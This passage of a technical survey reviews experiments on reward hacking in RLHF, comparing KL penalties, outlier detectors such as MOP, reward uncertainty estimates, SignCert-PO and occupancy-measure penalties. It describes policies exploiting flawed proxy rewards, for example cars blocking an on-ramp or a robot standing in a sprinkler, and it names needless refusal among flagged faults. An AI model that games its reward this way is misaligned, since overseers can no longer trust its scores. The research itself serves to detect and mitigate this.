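| Pythia 1B, summarization | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summarization | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summarization | 47.3% | 75.4% |
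| Pythia 6.9B, summarization | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Pythia 1B, chatbot | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chatbot | 66.1% | 69.5% |

Only the first row averages several runs, with standard deviations of 2.7 and 1.7 points. The gain in the third row is partly due to a weak baseline, since direct preference optimization reached 64.8% there. The method also helped without the gold model, raising the win rate on summarization from 57.0% to 70.4% when GPT-4.1 nano supplied both the training labels and the final judgments. The extra work added about 19% to the training time, and the gains had nearly levelled off by the fourth refit.

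Much of the gain in the earlier ablation came from moving the anchor of the KL penalty to the latest policy. This effectively weakens the penalty, so Ackermann and colleagues checked whether the ordinary method would do as well with a smaller penalty. None of the five values of $\beta$ they tried, from 0.001 to 0.05, matched the gold score of the full method. They also tried exponents from 0.001 to 0.03 for flattening the weights. The win rate stayed between 70.0% and 74.4%, compared with 64.4% for ordinary training. It showed no clear trend across exponents, so these tests do not show that a stronger correction works better.

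Policies at the same KL from the starting model had different gold scores, which is the most important result for KL as a gauge. The score at a given KL was higher with refitting than without it. It also depended on the refitting interval, and refitting every 100,000 samples worked better than every 10,000. Ackermann and colleagues suspect that PPO's estimates of expected reward are inaccurate just after each refit, which would make the first policy updates less reliable. If so, a run can increase KL through poor updates that have nothing to do with errors in the reward model.

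The method also needs the probability of every training response under the policy that wrote it, which engineers often lack.

### Drift in the model's view of the prompts

The usual KL covers only responses, but a language model also assigns probabilities to prompts. Zhou, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma*, tracked both during training on mathematics problems with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same problem and reinforces the better ones. A program checked the final answers, so there was no learned reward model.

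With the usual penalty on responses, response KL stayed almost flat, averaging 0.06, while prompt KL rose steadily, averaging 0.97. Penalizing prompt KL instead reduced it to 0.004 and raised response KL only to 0.10. On a set of 500 problems, accuracy averaged over sampling temperatures up to 1.0 was 68.8% with the response penalty and 80.9% with the prompt penalty.

Zhou and colleagues describe the main problem with the response penalty as reward hacking. In their ordinary GRPO runs, accuracy on the evaluation problems dropped from about 75% to 58.4% by step 240, while accuracy during training stayed high. But the same kind of answer check scored both, so the drop looks more like poor generalization or unstable sampling than a mistake in the reward. Their full method also gives more weight to prompts that are typical under the original model. Its advantage shrank from 9.9 points to 2.6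 when they sampled 16 answers per problem instead of 8. All the experiments used mathematics problems and Qwen models.

The result still shows a gap in what response KL measures. The training prompts were fixed, so the change in their probability came from changes in the model's weights that barely affected its responses to those prompts. Such changes might affect responses to other prompts, which a KL computed only on the training prompts would miss.

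### Training without a KL penalty

Many developers now train reasoning models without a KL penalty. Lambert lists GLM-5, whose developers removed the penalty to speed up improvement, and the recipes from Kimi K2 to K3, which have no reference policy. In a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and colleagues found that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they set it to zero. When Zhou and colleagues removed every KL term, however, training failed to converge.

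Developers can drop the penalty partly because these models mostly learn from rewards that a program can verify, which Lambert considers much less prone to overoptimization than learned reward models. Their success is therefore weak evidence about whether it is safe to ignore drift when the reward model is a neural network trained on preferences.

An alarm based on KL could often be wrong. In one public run without a KL penalty, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on about a million episodes. Its KL from the reference model rose and then fluctuated while the verified reward kept increasing, a pattern Lambert describes as healthy. Engineers still monitor KL because a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model, but this is a much cruder test than finding the point where a reward model stops being reliable.

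KL seems to predict how much a model forgets. Lambert cites experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues in which KL between the original and fine-tuned models, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in lost performance on earlier tasks. Forgetting can involve any part of a model's behaviour, so a measure that counts every change suits it, but a reward model's errors depend on a narrower set of changes.

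Developers of agents now worry more about a different kind of drift, between the policy that generates training episodes and the policy being trained. The two differ because long episodes often come from a slightly older copy of the policy, or from a separate program that computes slightly different probabilities. Newer methods therefore ignore training signals from tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the two. This keeps each update stable, but the comparison starts over with every batch, so a policy can pass it at every step and still end up far from the responses used to train the reward model.

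## Experiments on reward-model features: outliers, uncertainty and sensitivity

A reward model computes a list of features for every response it scores, so engineers can monitor those features during training with almost no extra computation. Unlike computing KL, this doesn't require the response's probability under any other model. Researchers have used the features to flag unusual responses, to estimate how uncertain a score is, and to find scores that a small change in the reward model would overturn. They mostly judged these signals by whether they helped train a better policy. Few experiments checked whether a signal rises when the reward model starts making mistakes.

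### A compressed feature space

An ordinary reward model's features carry a lot of information that has nothing to do with preferences, such as topic and wording. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, trained a reward model called InfoRM to discard as much of it as possible. A language model reads the response, and an extra layer outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each of 128 or 256 features. During training, InfoRM draws the features $s$ at random from this distribution, and a small network turns them into a score $r$. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the training loss is

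$$-\log\sigma\big(r(y_w)-r(y_l)\big)+\beta\sum_{y\in\{y_w,\,y_l\}}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(s\mid y)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big).$$

The second term penalizes the information that features carry about the response. A feature can carry this information only if its distribution departs from a standard normal, and every departure adds to the loss. Training therefore keeps the information that best predicts people's choices. Here $\beta$ sets the strength of this penalty and is unrelated to the policy's KL penalty.

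Despite the compression, InfoRM ranked held-out pairs from its training datasets about as accurately as an ordinary reward model. It was more accurate on all four outside benchmarks for each of four base models, though often by only a point or two.

To detect hacked responses, Miao and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Sample responses from the reference policy, compute their InfoRM features, and record the mean $m$ and covariance $S$.
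2. For each response from the current policy, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance $d^2=(s-m)^\top S^{-1}(s-m)$.
3. Convert the distance to a p-value, which is the chance that a reference response would lie at least that far from the mean. If the $k$ features are normally distributed, $d^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $k$ degrees of freedom.
4. Flag every response whose p-value is below 0.01. The flagged share is the Mahalanobis outlier probability, or MOP.

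With 128 features, a typical reference response lies 11.3 units from the mean, and the method flags any response beyond 13.0. If the policy hasn't drifted, MOP should be about 1%.

### Tests on four models and fifteen datasets

Miao and colleagues trained policies from Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and collected responses to prompts from 15 datasets. GPT-4 labelled each response as hacked or normal. In all 60 combinations of model and dataset, the hacked responses lay far from the reference responses, while the normal ones lay among them.

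They also tracked MOP during training, on three datasets for all four models and on all 15 for Llama 2. When the policy trained against an ordinary reward model, MOP stayed low at first and then rose sharply. In the later stages of such runs, the policy's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, fell markedly.

Only Mahalanobis distance separated hacked from normal responses in the one setting where several distances were compared, Llama 2 on prompts from AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of general instructions. Euclidean distances for the two groups overlapped heavily, and cosine distances were close to zero for nearly all responses. Mahalanobis distance probably separated them because it magnifies movement in directions where reference responses hardly vary.

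In the features of an ordinary reward model, outliers were more scattered and did not reliably correspond to hacked responses, so Miao and colleagues restrict MOP to InfoRM. An engineer can still train against an ordinary reward model and use InfoRM as a separate monitor. The sharp rises in MOP came from this setup, where the policy was exploiting a different model from the one used to measure its drift.

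When the policy trained against InfoRM, MOP stayed low throughout, but late in training the win rate still declined somewhat on prompts designed to test harmlessness. A monitor based on MOP could have missed that decline. The evidence is mixed, because MOP did rise on such prompts in some runs with a weak version of IBL, a training penalty on the same distance.

### What the GPT-4 labels measure

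GPT-4 saw only the prompt and the response, not the reward model's score, and looked for three faults: severe repetition, needless refusal and drifting off topic. A hacked label therefore means that a response has one of these faults, not that the reward model overrated it. Repetitive text and stock refusals are also easy to tell apart from ordinary answers. A fluent answer that cites an invented source would pass all three checks, and these experiments don't show whether InfoRM's features would expose it.

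The 15 datasets supplied different prompts for policies built from the same four base models, so the 60 combinations are not 60 separate training runs. Miao and colleagues show the separation in plots but do not report how many normal responses the 0.01 threshold would flag.

Two further steps make the p-values hard to interpret. Before measuring distances, Miao and colleagues apply a mapping that makes hacked responses stand out more. They also discard samples outside a high-probability region so that the remaining features look closer to a normal distribution. As a result, a p-value of 0.01 may no longer correspond to one reference response in a hundred. An engineer could avoid the problem by scoring a fresh set of reference responses and using the distance that 1% of them exceed as the threshold.

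The evidence that MOP gives early warning is weak. Miao and colleagues note that MOP rises when outliers appear, but MOP is a count of outliers, so this is almost guaranteed. Early stopping is a more useful test. On two datasets with Llama 2, stopping a run according to MOP gave a better policy than training to the end, with or without a KL penalty. They did not compare this with stopping at a fixed step, which might have worked equally well. They also had no gold reward model and did not report how long before the decline MOP began to rise.

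### Outliers that are not errors

Mahalanobis distance depends on where the reference responses lie, not on how the reward model uses the features. If a policy moves along a direction that has no effect on the reward, its responses still become outliers.

Even an outlier that affects the score may be an improvement. In the summary example, the reference policy writes one or two sentences equally often, with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A three-sentence summary is three standard deviations above the mean and has a p-value of 0.0027. The best possible policy always writes three sentences, yet its MOP would be 100%. Stopping as soon as MOP rose would lose some or all of that improvement.

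MOP can also miss a large shift that all responses share. Suppose InfoRM has 128 features and the policy shifts every response by three standard deviations in the same direction. The whitened shift, which measures the movement of the average, is 3, and an error that is linear in the features could change by up to three of its own standard deviations. But ordinary variation in the other 127 directions already puts each response about 11.3 units from the mean, and the shift increases this distance only to about 11.7, so MOP rises from 1% to about 4%.

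Conversely, the whitened shift can miss a change that MOP detects. If 2.5% of responses move ten units one way and another 2.5% move ten units the opposite way, the average doesn't change, so the whitened shift is zero. MOP rises to about 6% because it flags nearly all the responses that moved. MOP is therefore better suited to finding a small group of strange answers, and the whitened shift to finding a modest change across all answers. The two take about the same amount of computation, so an engineer could run both.

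### Uncertainty from the last layer

An outlier score measures distance from the reference responses. Another approach measures how well the preference data determined each response's reward. AdvPO, a 2024 training method, does this with the last-layer features of an ordinary reward model. According to Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, AdvPO builds a matrix from the reward model's features on its training data and uses the matrix to define a region of plausible reward functions. It then trains the policy against a pessimistic reward from that region.

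The uncertainty of a single response is a version of linear restricted coverage. With $\Sigma$ the average squared feature difference in the preference pairs, and $v$ the average features of the baseline, it is proportional to

$$u(y)=\sqrt{(\phi(y)-v)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\phi(y)-v)}.$$

Restricted coverage applies the same formula to the policy's average features. The average of the per-response distances is at least as large as the distance calculated from the average features. For a policy identical to the baseline, linear restricted coverage is zero, but the average of $u(y)$ is about 8 with 128 normally distributed features. If the reward model's score differences have a root-mean-square error of 0.1, the per-response formula would deduct an average of 0.8 points from this policy.

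The deduction is so large because it allows a different error in the reward weights for every response, while a real reward model has only one set of weights. When Miao and colleagues derive their training penalty from pessimism about the reward, they replace the worst case of the average reward with the average of each response's worst case, as if the two were equal. The second is generally more pessimistic. A constant deduction wouldn't affect training, which depends only on differences between responses. But if an engineer averaged $u(y)$ over a batch to estimate risk, the result would include a large amount unrelated to drift.

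Ono and colleagues also give a probabilistic version. It treats the last layer's weights as normally distributed around their fitted values, with a precision matrix

$$H=\sum_i \sigma_i(1-\sigma_i)\,\Delta\phi_i\,\Delta\phi_i^\top+\lambda I.$$

The sum is the information that the comparisons provide about the weights, where $\sigma_i$ is the predicted preference probability for comparison $i$, and $\lambda$ comes from the prior. Suppose a response scores $A$ points above the average response to the same prompt, and their features differ by $\Delta$. The uncertainty in $A$ is $s=\sqrt{\Delta^\top H^{-1}\Delta}$, and the probability that the response is actually below average is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $-A/s$. If $A$ is 0.6, that probability is 2% when $s$ is 0.3 and 31% when $s$ is 1.2.

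This kind of uncertainty still has a guarantee after the policy moves, but only if the true reward is linear in the frozen features (the realizability assumption here). Under that assumption, the formula applies to any response, however rare it was in the training data.

### Ensembles and pessimism

An ensemble estimates uncertainty by training several reward models and comparing their scores. Engineers then combine the scores by taking the mean, by taking the lowest, or by subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules are versions of one formula. Imagine an adversary who can replace the distribution $p$ of plausible rewards with a worse one, but pays $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the two. The lowest reward the adversary can achieve is

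$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{p}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

As $\beta$ grows, the penalty for changing the distribution becomes too large and $\tilde r$ approaches the mean. As $\beta$ approaches zero, $\tilde r$ approaches the lowest plausible reward. If $p$ is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, $\tilde r$ is exactly $\mu-\sigma^2/2\beta$. Hahami and colleagues suggest using the coefficient of the policy's KL penalty as $\beta$, which would leave engineers one fewer setting to tune by hand.

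The normal approximation can be badly wrong for a small ensemble. Suppose four of five reward models give a response 2 points and the fifth gives it $-1$. The mean is 1.4 and the sample variance is 1.8. With $\beta=0.05$, the exact formula gives $-0.92$, close to the lowest score, while the normal approximation gives $-16.6$, far below it. Hahami and colleagues point out that the approximation can fall below the lowest score, but still recommend it as the default for small ensembles because other features of the distribution are even harder to estimate than the variance. With five models, the estimated variance has a typical relative error of 71%.

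The scores' spread may still not reflect the true error. The formula takes $p$ as given, and Hahami and colleagues say it helps only if the uncertainty in $p$ is calibrated. Their work contains no experiments. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensemble members can share the same mistakes, in which case the variance stays small while the policy exploits those mistakes.

*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ensembles become more uncertain on unfamiliar text. It compared an ensemble of five reward models with its own model, PURM, which outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each score. The datasets included ordinary chat and five specialized collections, two of mathematics problems, one of legal questions, one in Chinese and one in Japanese. The ensemble's uncertainty was about the same on all of them, while PURM's was low on chat and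 higher on the specialized data.

However, PURM's result may have another explanation. Sun and colleagues define the uncertainty of a response by how much its score distribution overlaps with those of other responses. For two normal distributions with standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, let $D$ be the difference between their means and $V$ the sum of their variances. The overlap is

$$\sqrt{2\sigma_1\sigma_2/V}\;\,e^{-D^2/(4V)}.$$

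The average overlap depends on the scores as well as on their standard deviations. Suppose every response has a standard deviation of 1. The average overlap is 0.43 if the mean scores in a dataset have a spread of 3 points, and 0.94 if they have a spread of 0.5 points. PURM would therefore assign more uncertainty to a set of responses with similar scores than to a set with widely spread scores, even if the standard deviation of each response were the same.

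Defining uncertainty as overlap could be harmful in training because it gives a smaller uncertainty penalty to responses with unusually high scores, which are a common sign that the policy has found an exploit. A response that scores 4 points above the rest has an overlap with them of only 0.14, while a typical response has an overlap close to 1. PURM still worked better than an ordinary reward model in Sun and colleagues' experiments. The policy's win rate peaked at around step 600 and then fell with the ordinary model, but it kept improving for longer and reached a higher peak with PURM.

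They also reversed some of the preference labels before training. PURM's uncertainty rose until half the labels were reversed, then fell as the reversed preference became the consistent one. This is sensible for a measure of disagreement in the data, but it means that a reward model trained mostly on reversed labels would be confident in the wrong preferences.

### Calibrated intervals

Conformal prediction turns an uncertain prediction into an interval that contains the true value at a guaranteed rate. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply it to reward models trained on numerical ratings. Their model, UARM, predicts a range of quantiles for each response's rating and uses the median as the score. They set aside 20% of the training data for calibration and find how wide the intervals must be to contain at least 90% of the ratings in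 that set. A new rating is then guaranteed to fall inside its interval at least 90% of the time.

To compare UARM with other methods, each method was scored on the half of each test set where its own uncertainty estimates were lowest. The score was $R^2$, the share of the variation in ratings that the method's predictions explained.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
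| Random half, no uncertainty estimate | 0.357 | 0.563 | 0.850 |
| Dropout | 0.369 | 0.607 | 0.863 |
| Ensemble | 0.395 | 0.632 | 0.881 |
| Older conformal method with quantiles | 0.409 | 0.623 | 0.881 |
| UARM | 0.543 | 0.794 | 0.985 |

Dropout estimates uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of one network and comparing the results. The ensemble was only slightly better than choosing responses at random. Each method supplied both its own predictions and its own uncertainty estimates, so a higher $R^2$ could come from either.

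The main limitation is that every test set came from the same source as the training data. The conformal guarantee requires new responses to be exchangeable with the calibration responses, meaning that reordering the combined set would not change its joint distribution. Policy training breaks this condition as soon as the policy changes. In the worst case, the policy could learn to produce only the kinds of response that made up the 10% of failures. If each response has one fixed rating, all this policy's ratings would fall outside the interval, even though its KL divergence from the calibration distribution would be only $\log 10$, or 2.3 nats.

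Weighted versions of conformal prediction can correct for a known shift, but they need density ratios, so the problem of rare responses with enormous weights returns. Intervals may still widen on unfamiliar responses, but the guarantee doesn't require them to. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a severe shift during training could make UARM unreliable. They propose giving less weight to uncertain responses during policy training and state in their abstract that UARM reduces reward hacking. But their experiments cover only reward prediction, and they leave broader tests of policy training to future work.

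### How easily an update would change direction

Ono and colleagues start from how the policy uses a score. In methods such as GRPO, a response's advantage is its score minus the average score of its group, the responses the policy wrote to the same prompt. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely, so a reward error does the most damage when it gives the advantage the wrong sign.

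Their method, SignCert-PO, calculates how much the last layer's weights would have to change to flip that sign. If the weights change by a vector $e$, the advantage $A$ changes by $e^\top(\phi-\bar\phi)$, where $\phi$ is the response's feature vector and $\bar\phi$ is the group's average. The smallest change that can bring the advantage to zero has length

$$\Delta=\frac{|A|}{\|\phi-\bar\phi\|}.$$

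A response's certified sign-preservation radius, $\Delta$, is small when its score is close to the group average or its features are far from those of the group. During training, SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by $1-\epsilon/\Delta$, where $\epsilon$ is the size of weight change to guard against.

If two responses both score 0.6 above average and have feature distances of 3 and 12, their radii are 0.2 and 0.05. With $\epsilon=0.1$, the first response's advantage shrinks to 0.3. The second's becomes $-0.6$, so training makes the policy less likely to produce a response that the reward model scored above average.

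Unlike AdvPO, this needs no access to the reward model's training data, which engineers often don't have for models built by others. But without that data, the radius does not show which weights the data determined well. In the summary example with features $n$ and $n^2$, comparisons between one and two sentences determine the reward along the direction $(1,3)$ and provide no information along $(3,-1)$. If one response differs from its group along $(1,3)$ and another differs by the same distance along $(3,-1)$, with the same advantage, both would have the same radius.

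The certificate holds for any response, however far the policy has drifted. But it only guarantees that a similar last layer would give the same sign, and both layers could be wrong. It also doesn't cover changes in the rest of the network. Ono and colleagues prove that the radius for the last layer is never smaller than a first-order estimate of the radius for all the parameters, so the last-layer radius can overstate how robust a score is.

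### Win rates against AdvPO and BSPO

Ono and colleagues compared SignCert-PO with several other methods on summarization and on AlpacaFarm. One of these methods, BSPO, keeps the policy away from responses that the original data-generating policy would rarely produce, so it relies on probabilities instead of reward features. The table gives the percentage of final responses that a gold model preferred to the reference responses.

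| Method | Pythia 1B, summaries | Qwen 1.5B, summaries | Pythia 2.8B, summaries | Qwen 3B, summaries | Qwen 1.5B, AlpacaFarm | Qwen 3B, AlpacaFarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 15.7 | 27.3 | 25.2 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
| Ordinary training | 21.0 | 66.9 | 63.6 | 89.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 |
| Ensemble with variance penalty | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.1 | 81.8 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| BSPO | 40.4 | 78.3 | 50.0 | 63.1 | 31.3 | 43.8 |
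| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 69.1 | 90.0 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 91.2 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

SignCert-PO did best in five of the six comparisons. BSPO was clearly better with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on summaries, where SignCert-PO did no better than ordinary training. Some of the other margins are small, and four of the six results for BSPO come from a single run. Ono and colleagues wrote their own versions of AdvPO and BSPO because they found no public code. They also chose every method's settings by its win rate on the evaluation prompts, as judged by the gold model, which favours methods with more settings to try. The methods ranked in the same order on Pythia 1B when an unrelated model, Gemma 3 27B, judged the responses.

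The ensemble's poor result is a reason not to rely on disagreement between reward models. Its three models were smaller than the main one, but an ensemble of three full-sized models did no better on Pythia 1B, with a win rate of 5.9%.

The Pythia 1B runs also show how much a good detector could help without a new training method. Ordinary training ended with a win rate of 21.0%, but its best checkpoint reached 55.8%. An engineer with a perfect signal for when to stop would have gained nearly 35 points. The final SignCert-PO policy was only about 4 points better than that checkpoint.

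### Close calls mattered more than distance

The radius combines the size of the advantage and the distance in feature space. To see which had more effect on the weights, Ono and colleagues sorted the policy's responses by the weight that SignCert-PO gave them. The size of the advantage varied strongly from the lowest weights to the highest, while the distance changed comparatively little. SignCert-PO was therefore mostly reducing the influence of responses that scored close to the group average.

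They then trained a version that used only the size of the advantage, without measuring feature distance. On Pythia 1B, it reached a win rate of 54.3%, compared with 60.0% for the full method and 21.0% for ordinary training. This was about 85% of the full method's improvement. The remaining 6 points suggest that distance adds something, although each figure has a standard deviation of at least 2 points over three runs.

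This result weakens the case that drift in feature space predicts failure, because the size of the advantage doesn't depend on where the reward model's training data lie and so doesn't measure drift. Ono and colleagues illustrated their method with a toy problem of eight actions, in which the two exploitable actions had the highest scores and stood out only by their unusual features. In the language-model runs, close calls, where the advantage was small, accounted for more of the problem than unusual features did.

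Ono and colleagues found some direct evidence that the radius detects errors. They sampled eight responses to each of 500 prompts from the starting policy and sorted them by radius. Responses with a larger radius more often had the same advantage sign under the reward model and the gold model. They also added random noise to all the reward model's parameters and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the radius and how often the sign stayed the same. They repeated only the noise test on checkpoints from later in training, and the correlation stayed stable. However, the noise test measures whether a score is robust, not whether it is correct. The gold-model comparison does test correctness, but it covered only the starting policy, before training had changed it.

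SignCert-PO as a whole kept the policy where the reward model was more reliable. In ordinary training on Pythia 1B, the reward model's accuracy on pairs from the current policy fell toward 50% at high KL, while with SignCert-PO it stayed around 60%. SignCert-PO still needed a KL penalty, and with a very small one the true reward collapsed under both methods.

However, staying where the reward model is reliable doesn't necessarily improve the policy. Ono and colleagues set $\epsilon$ so that a fixed share of each batch has its advantage reversed. Compared with ordinary training on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, raising this share to 50% increased the reward model's average accuracy during training from 65.8% to 71.7% but lowered the policy's win rate from 66.9% to 53.6%. Because the share is fixed, the number of reversed responses is the same whether the reward model is working well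 or badly, so an engineer would have to track the radii to detect a problem.

### The policy's own hidden states

All these signals come from the reward model, so they share its blind spots. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) instead compares pairs of responses using the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes while reading each one. Two responses with the same preference label had more similar hidden states than a preferred and a rejected response, and the difference grew in the deeper layers. Pairs with more similar hidden states also had closer reward-model scores.

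R2M feeds the hidden states of the policy's last layer into the reward model. After each policy update, it retrains the small part of the reward model that combines these states with the reward model's own information. This requires no new human labels, because R2M treats the highest-scoring response to each prompt as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. Compared with a standard reinforcement-learning method, R2M raised the win rate by 5.2 to 8.0 points on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, and by 6.3 points on summarization.

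The correlations show that the policy's hidden states contain information about preferences, but Huang and colleagues did not use them to predict where the reward model is wrong. The retraining also cannot directly correct a wrong ranking, because the labels come from the reward model's own scores. If the reward model gives the highest score to an answer full of invented sources, R2M will train it to prefer that answer more strongly.

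Hidden states could still be useful for measuring drift, because they may represent things that the reward model's features leave out. But the policy changes during training, so the same text can have different hidden states at two checkpoints. Engineers could avoid this by running every response through a frozen copy of the starting policy and computing the whitened shift in its hidden states. Like KL, this measure would count changes that nobody cares about.

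### Detectors and training methods

These signals have been tested in very different ways. The table separates the use of a signal in training a policy from checks on whether it identifies bad responses or wrong scores.

| Signal | Direct check | Responses in that check | Use in policy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOP | GPT-4 labels for three visible faults | Trained policies | Early stopping and choice of settings |
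| Last-layer uncertainty (AdvPO) | None in the 2026 comparison | None | Pessimistic reward |
| Ensemble disagreement | Error on held-out ratings, unfamiliar datasets | Existing datasets | Penalty on variance |
| PURM's overlap | Reversed labels, unfamiliar datasets | Existing datasets | Penalty on uncertainty |
| UARM's interval width | Error on held-out ratings | Test sets from the same source | Proposed but not tested |
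| SignCert-PO's radius | Sign of the gold model's advantage | Starting policy only | Weight on each update |
| Policy hidden states (R2M) | Preference labels and score differences | Labelled pairs | Input to the reward model |

MOP is the only one of these measures that researchers tracked throughout training as a warning signal, and they had no true reward to compare it with. Ono and colleagues had a gold model and saved checkpoints, but they used the gold model to test the radius only at the start of training. Repeating that test at every checkpoint would show whether the radius still identifies wrong signs after the policy has moved, and would require no new human labels.

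## Experiments on training penalties: replacing KL with other distances

Researchers who propose an alternative to KL usually test it as a training penalty. They subtract the new distance from the reward, train a policy, and compare it with one trained under a KL penalty. The new penalties often produce better policies, but in several experiments the gain seems to come from letting the policy change more or from easier optimization. A more accurate estimate of the distance sometimes made the policy worse.

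### Penalizing the situations a policy reaches

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their occupancy-measure theory in five environments, each with a flawed proxy reward:

- In traffic control, a few autonomous cars share the road with human drivers. The proxy is average speed and the true reward is total commute time. Without a penalty, the cars block an on-ramp so that highway traffic can flow freely.
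- In pandemic control, the policy sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out the political cost.
- Glucose control uses the simulated diabetes patient described earlier.
- In the chatbot task, a small reward model is the proxy and a large one supplies the true reward.
- In a gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes. The proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered.

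A policy's action probabilities are easy to compute, but its occupancy measure has no formula. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore trained a discriminator, a network $d(s,a)$ that learns to tell the current policy's states and actions from the base policy's. With perfect training, $d$ equals the log density ratio, and the chi-squared divergence is the average of $e^{d}-1$ under the current policy. Each step's reward then becomes

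$$R'(s,a)=\tilde R(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{\hat\chi^2}}\,e^{d(s,a)},$$

so the policy pays most for situations that the base policy rarely reaches. They call this method occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO), and it alternates between updating the discriminator and updating the policy.

The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best coefficient for each penalty.

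| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Chatbot | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL, action probabilities | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared, action probabilities | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL, occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as actions | 6.86 |
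| Chi-squared, occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as actions | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not run | 8.54 |

In pandemic and glucose control, penalties on action probabilities left the policy about where it started. The chi-squared occupancy penalty closed 86% of the gap between the base policy and the policy trained on the true reward in glucose control, but only 11% in pandemic control. A version that compared only states did better in pandemic control, but its chi-squared form barely improved on the base policy in traffic.

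For the chatbot, using a penalty mattered far more than the choice of penalty. Training without one lost about 7 points. Chi-squared beat KL by 0.13 points, which is less than the standard deviation of the KL runs (0.27).

In the gridworld, the policy with the chi-squared occupancy penalty beat the one trained on the true reward, which is odd. The true reward has no errors to guard against, so the penalty must have helped in some other way, perhaps by keeping the robot near behaviour that already worked.

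The comparison also depends on tuning. Choosing the best coefficient $\lambda$ requires the true reward, which an engineer wouldn't have. In theory, $\lambda$ should be the proxy's standard deviation times $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward. For the chatbot, Laidlaw and colleagues tried values as low as a ten-thousandth of the standard deviation, which would be right under this formula only if the correlation were 0.999999995.

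*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* reran ORPO in the gridworld, using the formula to set the coefficient for correlations from 0.1 to 0.9. The nine resulting policies earned at most 0.84, while the reference policy earned 5.96 and ORPO with a tuned coefficient earned 9.10. The theorem guarantees that the best policy under a sufficiently strong penalty is no worse than the reference, so either the policy training or the discriminator must have failed.

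### More accurate distances, mixed results

The discriminator is a likely cause, because ORPO updates it only a few times for every policy update. It can therefore underestimate the density ratio in places where the reference policy almost never goes. A correct chi-squared penalty would be infinite for any state-action pair that the reference policy never visits. In the traffic environment, ORPO's policy still spent 0.04% of its time on state-action pairs missing from the sampled reference runs. Training the discriminator much longer cut this to 0.02%.

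More accurate discriminators did not reliably lead to better policies. The gain in true reward, measured in units of the reward's standard deviation under the reference policy, fell from 16.9 to 10.3 in traffic and from 6.3 to 4.0 in the gridworld. It rose slightly in glucose control, and in pandemic control it went from a loss of 1.0 to a gain of 1.2. Where the gain fell, the inaccurate discriminator may have allowed useful changes that an accurate one would have discouraged.

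The paper's own method, Max-Min, trains the policy against the worst reward function that has correlation $\rho$ with the proxy. If the policy raises the proxy by $g$ standard deviations, its worst-case gain in true reward is

$$\rho\,g-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}.$$

| Environment | ORPO, true gain | ORPO, worst case | Max-Min, true gain | Max-Min, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.9 | −19,600 | 12.7 | −268 |
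| Pandemic | −1.0 | −5.3 million | 1.3 | −63 |
| Glucose | 6,000 | −27.5 | 6,300 | −1.7 |
| Gridworld | 6.3 | −1.5 | 4.6 | −1.4 |
| Chatbot | 8.3 | −1.8 | 5.4 | −0.1 |

Max-Min, which optimizes the worst case, had the better worst case in every environment but a smaller true gain in three. Nine of the ten policies improved on the reference, but all ten had negative worst-case figures, so an engineer who required a positive guarantee would have rejected them all. An unchanged copy of the reference policy would score exactly zero, so training did not come close to maximizing its own objective.

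A second version, Linear Max-Min, considers only rewards that are linear in known features, much as restricted coverage limits the reward class. With the proxy's features, its worst case was 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in pandemic control. The true rewards also depend on commute time and political cost, which the proxies omit. Evaluating the same policies with the true reward's features lowered the worst cases to −0.12 and −0.17. The positive guarantees therefore depended on the true reward using only features the designers had included.

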